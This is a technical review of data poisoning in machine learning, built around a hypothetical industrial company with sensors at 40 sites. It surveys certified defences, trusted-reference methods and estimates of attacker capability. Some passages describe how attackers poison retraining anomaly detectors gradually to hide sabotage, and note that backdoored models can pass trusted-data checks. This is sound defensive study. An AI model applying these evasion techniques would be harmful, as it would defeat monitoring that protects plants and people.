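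### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These gains are small, and much larger ones may be impossible. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learning method needs at least *n* clean records to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* malicious records in a set of *N*. The actual limit may differ from *N*/*n* by a constant factor, which the conjecture does not specify.

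If one record in 500 is malicious, a sample of 500 will contain one malicious record on average, so a learning method that needs 500 records can hardly avoid malicious ones. For the company, that rate corresponds to *N*/*n* = 100,000/500 = 200 malicious records. Deep Partition Aggregation with 200 groups tolerates 49 or 50 when the vote is 150 to 50, about a quarter of that number, and at most 100, or half of it, for any vote. If the conjecture is true, a better way of combining the models would not raise the tolerance from 0.05% of the records to 5%.

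If the company collected more data, it could tolerate more malicious records, but the share it could tolerate would stay at about 1/*n*. The extra data would therefore help against an attacker who can falsify only a fixed number of records, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the sensors.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for three simplified tasks: matching categories to their names, memorizing the labels of unrelated inputs, and separating classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows what clean data looks like and can remove records as well as add them. It applies to each prediction separately, so predictions about an obvious fault that a model can learn from 20 records would tolerate far more malicious data than predictions about a subtle fault that takes 2,000.

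It therefore helps to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues did this for images by training on a wider variety of altered copies, such as rotated ones. At the same accuracy, Deep Partition Aggregation then tolerated about twice as many malicious records on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. If the company's models needed only 250 records each, it could train 400 of them, and a vote of 300 to 100 would tolerate 99 or 100 malicious records.

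### Measuring how much each model can withstand

Deep Partition Aggregation is based on the pessimistic assumption that a single malicious record is enough to switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model could withstand. If each of the company's 200 models could withstand 20 changed labels, an attacker would need to change 21 to switch one vote. Switching 50 votes would take 1,050 changed labels instead of 50.

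This makes large groups more attractive, because a model trained on more data may be harder to mislead. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 10 models tolerated 219 changed labels for the median image, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000. On the digits, a vote among 12 models tolerated 356, compared with 82 for a vote among 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data often had stronger certificates than a vote, and question whether dividing the data helps.

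Their results cover only changed labels, so they provide little evidence about false sensor readings. The calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents exact certificates for ordinary training and a wider range of attacks. It uses an optimization technique that handles yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a given record. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method of this type could handle only a few hundred training records.

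### When an attacker captures a whole sensor or site

Certificates that count records offer little protection against an attacker who captures equipment. Each of the company's 1,000 sensors contributes 100 records. If the company assigns records to 200 groups at random, those from one captured sensor will reach about 79 groups. A vote of 150 to 50 can tolerate only 50 affected groups, so capturing one sensor is enough to void the certificate.

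A captured gateway controls 2,500 records, an average of 12.5 for each group. The chance that at least one of the 200 groups contains none of these records is less than one in 1,000. The attack may still fail, since 97.5% of each group's records are genuine, but the company no longer has a proof that it will fail.

This problem extends beyond voting. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that merging the data from all sources and then applying a robust training method cannot give a robust result when whole sources may be malicious. The defender therefore has to track which source each record came from.

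The company could therefore make each site a group and train 40 models on 2,500 records each. The captured site then controls one vote out of 40, however many false records it sends. The result of a 30-to-10 vote is safe against nine or ten captured sites, up to a quarter of the sites. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) also recommends keeping each source's data in a separate "sandbox", but notes that honest sources often differ from one another.

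Such differences matter because each model learns from only one site. Suppose an honest site with old pumps has 500 of the company's 1,000 fault records. The other 39 models have about 13 fault records each, probably too few to learn from. Only one model can recognize the old pumps' faults, so the other models will outvote it.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) showed how severe this effect can be by simulating 100 participants who each had images of only two of the ten digits. When participants with the same digits were grouped together, no model learned to recognize all ten, and the vote was right only 26.7% of the time, even without an attack. Putting participants with different digits in each group raised accuracy to 90.2%.

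### Groups of several sites

A compromise is to put several whole sites in each group. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a certificate of this kind for federated learning, in which each site keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a server. It assigns participants to groups by user ID, trains a model for each group and takes a vote. The certificate holds for up to a certain number of malicious participants, even if they falsify all of their data and send any update they like.

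In one test, Cao and colleagues divided the handwritten digits among 1,000 participants in 500 groups. With 100 malicious participants, they could guarantee correct answers for 81% of test images. The figure fell to 74% when the participants had different mixes of digits. They also used sensor readings from 30 people's phones to recognize activities such as walking and lying down. They trained 500 models, each on data from two randomly chosen people, and could still guarantee some correct answers when eight of the 30 were malicious.

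The company has only 40 sites, so larger groups would leave fewer models to vote. With eight groups of five sites, each model would learn from 12,500 records, but even a unanimous vote would be safe against only three or four captured sites.

Nakada and colleagues tried to improve the groups by mixing participants with different data. The server first has every participant train briefly, uses their updates to estimate which participants have similar data, and then spreads similar participants across the groups. With 100 participants in 20 groups, this method could guarantee correct answers for more than 80% of digits with five malicious participants, compared with only two for random grouping.

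However, the groups now depend on what the participants send. A malicious participant can influence which group it joins, as Nakada and colleagues acknowledge, and it might also change how the server groups honest participants. The certificate does not account for this, because it assumes that each malicious participant affects only one group. Attackers cannot influence the groups in this way when the server assigns them by a fixed ID.

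### Certificates for data that arrives over time

Most of the recent certificates are for images or text. For example, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers an AI agent's choice of software tool when 0.5% of the training data is malicious. There seem to be no certificates specifically for forecasts from sensor data. *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence against backdoors in forecasting models, worked on a traffic dataset at every share of malicious data tested, but these experiments do not rule out a better attack.

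Load forecasts are numbers, so the company can't combine them by majority vote, but it could take the median of its 200 forecasts. If an attacker controls 50 of the models, the median still stays within roughly the middle half of the forecasts the models would have made without the attack. This limits the error if the honest models broadly agree.

Overlapping records are a harder problem. Forecasting models often learn from stretches of past readings, such as the last 60 minutes, with a new stretch starting every minute. One false reading then appears in 60 training records. If those records were assigned to groups at random, they would reach about 52 of the 200 groups, enough to void the certificate in the earlier example.

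Grouping by time keeps most of these records together. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained one model on each month's data and took a vote among the most recent ones. An attack that began six months ago can affect only the six latest models, even if it falsified every record since then. Suppose the company uses 24 monthly models, and the 18 older ones vote 15 to 3 for "normal". The six newer models could raise the vote for "fault" to nine at most, so the prediction would stay "normal".

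Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines, which the models sorted by topic. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the correct predictions were provably safe from attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier. A company that already retrains every month needs little extra training to use the method, since it can keep its earlier models. But those models become less accurate as the plant changes, and an attacker who slowly poisons the data for more than a year could affect most of the votes.

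The certificate also requires timestamps that the attacker cannot choose, just as grouping by site requires reliable records of where the data came from. An attacker with access to the historian could put false readings in every group by inserting them under old dates or the names of other sites.

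## The case for relying on something the attacker cannot alter

Filtering and voting both depend on the malicious share of the data staying below some limit, and voting by site or by month also needs records of origin that the attacker cannot forge. A third approach relies mainly on a trusted reference, which is a dataset, sensor or record of origin that the defender has good reason to believe the attacker could not alter. A defender who has one may no longer need to assume that most of the data is genuine, but must know which parts of the data are safe.

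The argument for this approach starts with a limit on what anyone can learn from unprotected data. Supporters also have evidence that a small protected reference can be enough when most of the other data is malicious.

### Why a recording cannot prove that it is clean

An attacker who controls half the sites can create a tie that no method can break without outside information. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved that altering a single sensor's records can have a similar effect when engineers compute a controller directly from recorded measurements.

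In this setting, each sensor reading is a fixed weighted sum of the plant's internal quantities, such as speeds and temperatures, but the engineers do not know the weights. They run the plant, record its inputs and sensor readings, and put the inputs and some of the readings in protected storage. The attacker knows everything about the plant and can change the other readings in any way.

Suppose plant A has two sensors, which read *y*₁ and *y*₂. Plant B behaves the same way, except that its first sensor also picks up part of what the second measures, so its true reading is *y*₁ + *a*·*y*₂. An attacker who subtracts *a*·*y*₂ from each stored reading of that sensor makes plant B's records identical to plant A's clean ones. The table shows this for *a* = 0.5.

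| Second sensor, both plants | First sensor, plant A | First sensor, plant B | Attacker subtracts | Stored for plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A detector that has only the stored records must give the same answer for both plants, so it either misses the attack on plant B or raises a false alarm at plant A. A controller computed from these records will suit plant A. In plant B, it will receive a live reading of 12 where the records predict 10, and its corrections could make the plant unstable.

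Assuming that the attacker can reach only a few sensors does not help, because this attack changes only one. Extra sensors help only if the engineers know how the readings should relate to one another. In the earlier example of 25 sensors at one site, the attacker had to control about half of them because the defender knew that they all measured the same temperature.

Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected records cannot improve a controller's worst-case performance. For every plant that fits the protected records, the attacker could have produced any unprotected records by changing that plant's true readings. The unprotected records therefore rule out none of these plants, and engineers who design for the worst case can ignore them.

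For the same reason, an operator cannot use the records to guarantee that an unprotected output, such as the pressure in a tank, will stay within a hard safety limit. Even if the real plant is safe, the records are also consistent with an unsafe one. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the records of every output that has such a limit.

Some attacks may still be detectable despite these results, because a clumsy attacker might leave values that no plant of this kind could produce. But no detector can certify a recording as clean from the recording alone. Certification becomes possible if the engineers know how the sensors relate to the plant, or if a long enough stretch of the recording is free of attacks. This limit therefore matters most for methods that learn everything from data without using the plant's physics.

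### Repairing old records with live readings

Shinohara and colleagues' remedy, Secure DeePC, relies on the protected records and on live readings, which they assume the attacker cannot falsify. It builds on data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC. An ordinary DeePC controller combines past stretches of the recording to match the last few moments. It uses the same combination to predict how the plant would respond to different inputs, then chooses inputs that make the plant follow the target while staying within its limits.

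Secure DeePC works as follows:

1. Control the plant using only the protected records, ignoring any limits on the other outputs, and add small random changes to the inputs.
2. Collect live readings from all the sensors until the inputs have varied enough to reveal how the plant responds.
3. Use these readings to find a formula that gives each unprotected output from recent inputs and protected outputs.
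4. Apply the formula to the old recording to work out what the unprotected sensors really measured.
5. Switch to ordinary DeePC with the repaired recording and enforce all the limits.

The formula in step 3 has the form

*y*ᵤ(*k*) = *F* *ζ*(*k*)

Here *y*ᵤ(*k*) is the unprotected outputs at time *k*, *ζ*(*k*) is the inputs and protected outputs over the preceding moments, and *F* is a table of weights calculated from the live readings. Subtracting the reconstructed values from the stored ones shows exactly what the attacker changed. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the live readings come from outside the recording.

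The formula exists only if the protected outputs, followed over time, determine the plant's whole state. Engineers can calculate speed from a series of positions, for example, so they may not need to protect the speed records. The repair can fail if too few outputs are protected.

Shinohara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pendulum. They protected the records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle, while the attacker subtracted the position from every stored speed. A standard version of DeePC lost control in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected records followed its target well but exceeded the speed limit. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at the start, before it had repaired the recording, and then stayed within all the limits.

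This defence is suited to stopping an attacker who has reached the historian but not the sensors. An attacker who has captured a gateway can falsify the live readings too. Step 3 would then learn a false formula, and step 4 would write the attacker's values into the old records. Shinohara and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also assume noise-free measurements, since noise generally prevents an exact repair.

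### Testing each source against verified records

A defender who has some verified records can also use them to test the rest. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, combined such records with provenance (information about where each record came from and what has happened to it since). They developed the method further in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018).

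The method groups records by origin, such as the device they came from or the version of its software. For each group, it trains one model on all the unverified records and another on all of them except that group. It then tests both models on the verified records and discards the group if the model trained without it does better. The 2018 version first measures how much accuracy normally changes when it leaves out a group of honest records, and discards a group only if removing it improves accuracy by more than this. Testing a whole group makes the harm easier to detect than testing single records.

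Provenance does not show that a reading is true. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a regulator that places sensors around factories and trains a model on the readings to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical beside a sensor on days when the air is likely to be good, so that the model learns to treat the chemical as harmless. The sensor works correctly and its signatures are genuine, but the model trained on its readings is still wrong.

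In 2018, the researchers simulated ten devices and gave the defender 300 verified records. The method still improved accuracy when seven devices were malicious. The 2017 results were weaker. With 100 records per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were malicious. With 50 records per device, it raised accuracy from 50%, no better than chance, to 83% when half were malicious, but only to 56% when seven in ten were.

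The method works poorly in such cases because leaving out one malicious device makes little difference when six others remain. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting from the verified records instead and adding one source at a time. Grouping the sources differently could also help. If 20 of the company's 40 gateways share a software flaw, testing them site by site leaves at least 19 malicious sites in the comparison. Leaving out sites by software version would remove all 20 at once.

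The researchers also tried the method without verified records. They set aside half of each group's records for testing, and when judging a group, they left its own records out of the test. This version helped only when less than 25% of the data was malicious. The verified records, more than the provenance, allowed the method to cope with a malicious majority.

Without verified records, one malicious device can hide another. In one simulation, device A shifted the model's boundary between two classes, and device B added records with false labels that fitted the shifted boundary. Leaving out device A moved the boundary back towards the correct position, so the model's predictions disagreed with device B's false labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so device A passed the test. To address this, the researchers test the remaining devices again each time they find a malicious one.

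### Several candidate answers and a few verified records

When honest data is in the minority, a defender may still be able to narrow the possible answers. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied list-decodable learning, in which a method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. For the earlier tie between two groups of 20 sites, the list would contain both 50 and 70 degrees.

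The list stays short for the same reason that filtering can work. False data that does serious harm looks different from honest data, and here it forms its own group. Suppose only 10 of the company's 40 sites are honest. The true answer must have the support of a quarter of the sites, and 40 sites can form only about four separate groups of that size. In general, if a share *α* of the data is honest, the list needs about 1/*α* answers.

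The defender then needs a way to choose among the candidate answers. In what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, the defender does this with a small set of carefully checked records. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 4 answers to 16 roughly doubles it. In some cases, one verified record is enough.

When the task is to estimate the average of many measured quantities, the best answer on the list has an error of at most a constant times

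*σ* √(log(2/*α*) / *α*)

Here *σ* is the largest standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. The limit nearly doubles when the honest share falls from 25% to 10%, but it does not depend on the number of quantities. An average of a few verified records becomes less accurate as that number grows. The unverified data is therefore useful even when most of it is false.

Shinohara and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about unprotected records because they assumed the attacker could change all of them, while Charikar and colleagues assume that at least a known share is honest. A trusted reference can replace the assumption that most of the data is honest, but unverified data adds nothing in the worst case unless the defender can assume something about it.

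The guarantees are also weak for some models. For a simple linear classifier, the limit that Charikar and colleagues calculated was too loose to be useful. Even for averages, accuracy is expensive. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, studied data that follows a bell curve of known width. They proved that an error of at most *ε* requires a list whose length grows roughly as

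exp( log²(1/*α*) / *ε*² )

with a constant factor in the exponent. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, which would turn a list of 100 answers into one of 100 million. The number of verified records that their method needs to choose from the list grows much more slowly, by a factor of about 16.

### Servers with trusted data

In federated learning, the server cannot check the sites' records, but it can test the models that the sites send. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a trusted dataset for this purpose. In each round, the server splits the models into two groups by their loss on the trusted data and averages only the low-loss group. The method doesn't require the number of malicious sites to be known, and in principle it needs only one honest site.

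The reason is easiest to follow if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Suppose the loss on the trusted data is always within *δ* of the true loss. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted data as any honest one, so

true loss of chosen model ≤ average true loss of honest models + 2*δ*

The limit depends on *δ*, not on how many models are malicious. If the trusted data is typical of what the model will face, *δ* shrinks as the trusted dataset grows.

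Kritharakis and colleagues tested the method with ten participants, five of them malicious. When the malicious participants swapped the labels of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at 98.4% with the new method but fell to 36.7% with simple averaging and 49.8% with Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates most similar to one another. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, Multi-Krum did about as well as the new method. The researchers did not test a malicious majority, and all the participants had similar data.

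The server can catch only harm that affects the model's performance on its trusted records. A model with a backdoor could have a low loss on those records and still respond to the attacker's trigger.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested *FedGuard* against a malicious majority. Of the 30 participants, 27 were malicious and used seven kinds of attack at once. The participants also had very different mixes of data. FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.3% on traffic signs, compared with 97.3% and 99.2% for simple averaging without any attack.

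FedGuard relies on a trusted server, a small clean dataset and knowledge of how attackers behave. The server sends the clean dataset to every participant, who must add 100 copies of it to their training data. A model trained as instructed should classify these records with very high confidence, while tampering usually reduces that confidence. Before training starts, the server simulates honest participants and known attacks, and trains a classifier to distinguish them by their models' confidence on the clean records. The server then uses the classifier to check each real participant separately, so malicious participants cannot evade detection by outnumbering honest ones.

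The clean dataset was 0.01% of the data, or about seven digit images. That is too few to include all ten digits, so the test mainly checks whether a participant trained as instructed. Malicious participants receive the same images, so an attacker might train a model to be confident about them and fail on others. None of the seven attacks was designed to get past FedGuard in this way. The results are good evidence that FedGuard can stop familiar attacks when a large majority of participants are malicious, but weaker evidence that it can stop attackers who have studied it.

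### Trust from radio signals

A trusted reference can also be a physical signal. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways for robots, vehicles and sensors to assess each other using the radio waves that carry their messages. In a Sybil attack, one device pretends to be many. Its messages may carry 20 different names, but they all come from the same place, which a receiver can detect by measuring the signals' direction.

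Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* how much such signals can help devices agree on a value, such as an average temperature, by repeatedly exchanging figures with their neighbours. Without these signals, honest devices are guaranteed to agree only if the number of malicious devices is less than half of the network's connectivity, a measure of how many separate routes link the devices.

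Yemini and colleagues assume that each message also comes with a trust value between 0 and 1. Single values are unreliable, but they average more than ½ for honest senders and less than ½ for malicious ones. Each device adds up how far a neighbour's values lie above or below ½:

*β* = (*α*₁ − ½) + (*α*₂ − ½) + … + (*α*ₙ − ½)

It uses the neighbour's figures only while *β* is zero or more. If honest senders average ½ + *d*, the chance of wrongly excluding one after *n* messages is at most exp(−2*nd*²). With an average of 0.6, the limit is 13.5% after 100 messages and less than 0.005% after 500.

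The honest devices will then eventually agree, even if malicious ones make up more than half of the network's connectivity. They may not agree on exactly the right value, because malicious devices can have some influence before the honest ones identify them. Waiting longer before the first exchange reduces this error. The proof also requires the honest devices to form a connected network and the trust values to be independent of one another. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (2025) extends the idea to devices with competing goals, each of which takes several trust readings per round.

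For the company with 40 sites, radio signals could expose one captured gateway that poses as 20 others. They would probably not expose 20 real captured gateways, because each would still transmit from its usual place. Gil and colleagues stress that a device with a confirmed identity is not necessarily trustworthy. If the trust values of captured devices average exactly ½, more messages do not help, and if the average is higher, they make the wrong conclusion more certain.

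### When the reference is poor

A reference that is too small gives unreliable results. A model that is right 90% of the time will typically get between 87 and 93 out of 100 test records right, so a test on 100 verified records can miss a 1-point change in accuracy. In their 2018 tests, Baracaldo and colleagues needed at least 100 verified records to improve on having no defence and 380 to come close to perfect detection, with about 1,200 unverified records. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from trusted data. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same seven or so digit images as FedGuard, its accuracy was about 27% with 90% of participants malicious.

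References also go out of date. Suppose the true temperature was 50 degrees when the company verified a reading, and has since fallen to 45. If malicious sites now report 52, the old reading will be closer to the false value than to the true one. A server with old test data could reject honest models that have learned from a change in production. If a plant has worn since the original recording, the wear would look like an attack to Secure DeePC, because its formula describes the plant as it is now. Trust values have a similar problem. A device that has sent 1,000 messages with an average value of 0.6 has built up a total of 100. If an attacker then captures it and its values fall to 0.4, its neighbours will need another 1,000 messages to cancel that total.

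A reference from one place may not suit another. Suppose the company verifies records only at modern sites near its head office. A model trained on data from the remote site with old pumps might do worse on those records, so a server could reject it, and a provenance test could discard half of the company's fault records. If the company used the verified records to choose among candidate answers, it would choose the one that suits the modern sites best. An honest remote site might also get low trust values because its radio reception is poor. The company could verify some records at every kind of site, but someone would have to travel there, and rare faults might not occur during the visit.

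The most serious failure is a compromised reference, because these methods have no second check on it. By altering 300 verified records, equal to only 0.3% of the 100,000 the company wants to check, an attacker could make it discard honest sites and keep malicious ones. Forged provenance could put false records into an honest site's group. In Secure DeePC, false values in the protected records would spread to every output that it reconstructs. FedGuard could distribute the attack to honest sites. If the company's clean dataset were 0.01% of the size of the data it wants to check, it would have 10 records, and each site would add a total of 1,000 copies of them to its own 2,500 records. If those 10 were poisoned, the copies would make up more than a quarter of every honest site's training data.

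A small reference is at least easier to guard than 1,000 sensors. The company could keep verified records offline or have technicians take readings with their own instruments. It could also divide the reference among several people or places so that no single breach would corrupt all of it, but it would then have to assume that most of them were trustworthy.

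## How much data attackers can corrupt, and how much they need

Whether a company can rely on filters and votes among models depends on how much data an attacker can control in practice and how much a successful attack needs. Researchers disagree about both, partly because some count malicious records and others malicious devices.

### The argument that attackers control very little

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research on federated learning greatly overstates the number of malicious participants in systems already in use, such as the one that trains next-word prediction for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. At the time, the leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, and the leading defences allowed for up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have had to control 250 million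 phones to reach 25%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much lower shares realistic. An attacker who can only falsify the data on a device might reach 0.1% of participants, or a million phones in Gboard's case. An attacker who wants to send arbitrary updates has to break into each device, and might reach 0.01%, or 100,000 phones.

The main reason is cost. At about $25 each, 100,000 basic phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead pay for access to phones that someone else has infected, or exploit a flaw in a popular app. Either way, the attacker would have to evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code working whenever the app or the training changed. Someone with that much access could also use it for bank fraud or ransomware.

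These shares are estimates that Shejwalkar and colleagues based on surveys and discussions with experts, without counting malicious participants in a working system. They make an exception for an insider at the company that makes the app, who might compromise 10% of the phones or more but could then probably control the server too, which most defences assume to be honest.

The researchers then measured how much damage such small shares could do when the server simply averages the updates. The table gives the model's accuracy.

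| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of participants falsify data | 0.01% send arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Falsified data did little harm, while arbitrary updates did more with a tenth as many malicious participants. Simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update, kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. But all of these attacks were meant to make the model worse in general, so the results are weak evidence that the defences would stop backdoors, which barely affect general accuracy.

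The estimates are also hard to apply to a company with few devices. If a company has 1,000 sensors and 40 sites with one gateway each, one sensor is 0.1% of the sensors and one gateway serves 2.5% of the sites. An attacker who captures even one device therefore reaches or exceeds the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

They treat systems with up to 100 participants, such as banks or hospitals, separately. In their tests of these systems, falsified data had no effect even on simple averaging. They consider arbitrary updates unlikely there because the participants have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. Industrial sites also have contracts and professional staff, but many still run old equipment that is hard to secure.

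The argument from cost is also weaker for industrial targets, because a state-backed group does not need the attack to make money. Kravchik and colleagues point out that states back many of the groups that attack industrial control systems, and that these groups prepare attacks on particular facilities using flaws nobody else knows about.

The tests also support capping the number of records from each site, as suggested earlier. Shejwalkar and colleagues let each malicious participant hold up to 100 times as much data as the average honest one, and found that limiting each participant's data was a highly effective defence against falsified data.

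### When one flaw exposes many devices

Compromising a large share of devices one at a time takes an attacker a lot of work. If many devices have the same flaw, the attacker may need to develop only one exploit.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each of the company's 40 gateways, independently of the others. The attacker captures two gateways on average, and the chance of capturing 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose 20 of the gateways run the same software, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that opens all 20. The average is still two, but the chance of capturing 20 or more is now at least 5%.

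The company therefore cannot use an estimate of the average malicious share to judge how likely it is to face a malicious majority. An estimate of 0.1% could be accurate in most years but far too low in the year someone finds the flaw.

Fake identities can have the same effect without any further break-ins. If the company lets new sites register without a check, an attacker with one captured gateway could register 39 fake sites and control 40 of the 79 apparent sites, a majority.

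Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that some other security system prevents attackers from creating large numbers of fake accounts. They think a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Their low estimates therefore apply only where those checks work.

### Insiders in participatory sensing

In participatory sensing, members of the public use their phones or vehicles to measure things like temperature and traffic speed. Gisdakis, Giannetsos and Papadimitratos (2015), in *SHIELD*, expect many of these participants to be malicious. Digital signatures and access controls keep outsiders from sending data, but an infected phone still has valid credentials. Malware infects phones in large numbers, so in their words "one cannot expect that such internal adversaries will be a small minority". They cite research on Android malware in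 general and did not measure how many participants in a real sensing project were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree with them, and both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a measured share of malicious participants.

SHIELD is a filter for this setting, and it needs no earlier data on what is normal. It works as follows:

1. Divide the map into small areas, such as stretches of road, where honest readings should be similar.
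2. Convert each phone's series of measurements into degrees of support for each possible value.
3. Within each area, find the large group of reports that resemble one another, and label the rest as false.
4. Merge neighbouring areas whose accepted readings are similar, and repeat the labelling for the merged areas.
5. Train three classifiers on the labelled reports, and let them vote on each new one.
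6. Retrain if new reports conflict too strongly with the accepted ones, since conditions may have changed.

Gisdakis and colleagues tested SHIELD on readings from 40 sensors at a convention centre and on simulated traffic with 250 drivers, using false reports they created themselves. With 45% of the reports false, SHIELD classified almost all of the convention centre's readings correctly. In the traffic tests, it separated false reports from honest ones perfectly when their speed ranges overlapped by 35%, but its accuracy fell to about 60% when the overlap was 80%. False reports this close to honest ones also distort the result less.

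Although 45% is far more than most filters can tolerate, SHIELD needs an honest majority in each area because it learns what most of that area's reports have in common. It also needs a separate system to block fake identities. Its results do not show that a filter can work when malicious insiders are the majority.

An attacker with a small share of all the phones can still have a majority in one area, because phones can report false locations and the malicious ones can all claim to be there. Gisdakis and colleagues tested attackers who chose areas to corrupt the answers to as many user queries as possible. These attackers did well with good estimates of how many honest users were in each area, but much worse with poor ones.

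The company would have the same problem if its central store accepted whatever site name came with a record. A captured gateway could send its 2,500 records under another site's name. They would still be only 2.5% of the company's records, but half of the records for that site.

### Poisoning detectors that retrain on live data

Experiments on industrial anomaly detectors give a better idea of how much data an attacker must corrupt. An attacker has to poison these detectors gradually, with false readings that raise no alert.

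The ten attacks that Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide in 2020 came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues found that most attacks on data from the same plant succeeded. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew exactly how the detector worked. In each of the seven attacks, the attacker made this sensor report a false water level so that a tank would overflow or run dry.

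The researchers calculated the false readings in two ways. Interpolation starts with normal readings and moves them halfway towards the planned attack. If this would raise an alert, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the detector retrains on the false readings, and the attacker moves them halfway again. The gradient method works backwards through the detector's training to calculate which change to the false readings would do most to hide the planned attack.

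The table shows how many of the seven attacks succeeded. Each poisoning sample is a sequence of false readings. The first column gives the number of successive time steps that the detector reconstructed together.

| Time steps | Successes with interpolation | Samples needed | Successes with gradient method | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1–11 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1–31 | 5 | 1–9 |
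| 20 | 6 | 4–35 | 5 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 | 5–39 | 4 | 9–11 |

Both papers used essentially the same two methods, so a change in the setup probably explains much of the difference between their results. The recordings of the SWaT attacks contain only the false water levels, and the true levels are unknown. In 2022 the researchers therefore simulated the attacks by making the same changes to recordings of normal operation. Their detectors also monitored only the three or four of the plant's 51 signals most closely related to each attack.

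Repeat tests used one type of attack on each of two water-distribution datasets, one simulated and one from a test plant. Poisoning succeeded in 14 of 16 configurations.

Because recorded data cannot show how a plant would react to false readings, Kravchik and colleagues also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with working controllers. They designed four attacks, each of which would force the plant to shut down by falsifying one sensor's readings.

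In one of them, the sensor that measures the flow out of a vessel reports too high a value for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve in response, and liquid builds up in the vessel. When the false reports stop, the measured flow suddenly looks far too low, so the controller opens the valve. The liquid rushes into the next vessel and the plant shuts down.

All four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts during each attack. With poisoning, it raised none during three of the attacks. It raised 71 during the attack on the flow sensor, but these came just before the shutdown, too late to be a useful warning.

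These are simulations and tests on recorded data, and they do not show that anyone has poisoned a detector at a working plant. Kravchik and colleagues mention one real attack, by the Stuxnet malware on nuclear centrifuges in Iran, but as an example of stealthy sabotage, not data poisoning.

### Why gradual poisoning often fails

The chemical plant attacks needed a lot of preparation. Falsifying one sensor's readings made the controllers change other signals, which could raise an alert. The poisoning could also shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns, using about 500 to 20,000 simulated cases for each attack. An attacker without an accurate simulation might have to experiment on the plant itself, with a high risk of discovery.

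Gradual poisoning can also take a lot of false data, even from a single sensor. In tests with artificial signals, the attacker often had to supply several times as much data as the detector had originally trained on. One attack took 52 poisoning samples against an original training set of length 10. An attacker who controls one sensor in 1,000 may therefore have to falsify most of that sensor's recent history.

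Collecting so much false data takes time. Given unlimited time, the methods could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial signals. But a real plant changes during a long attack, which can undo the poisoning, and an operator has longer to notice that something is wrong. The researchers therefore stopped each attempt after 300 steps.

The attacker also has to know which detector the company uses. In one set of tests, 32 attacks succeeded against the training method the attacker had planned for, but only 13 of them worked against a second method and only 9 against a third. All 70 attempts failed against a different type of neural network, although the poisoning made the planned attack look less unusual.

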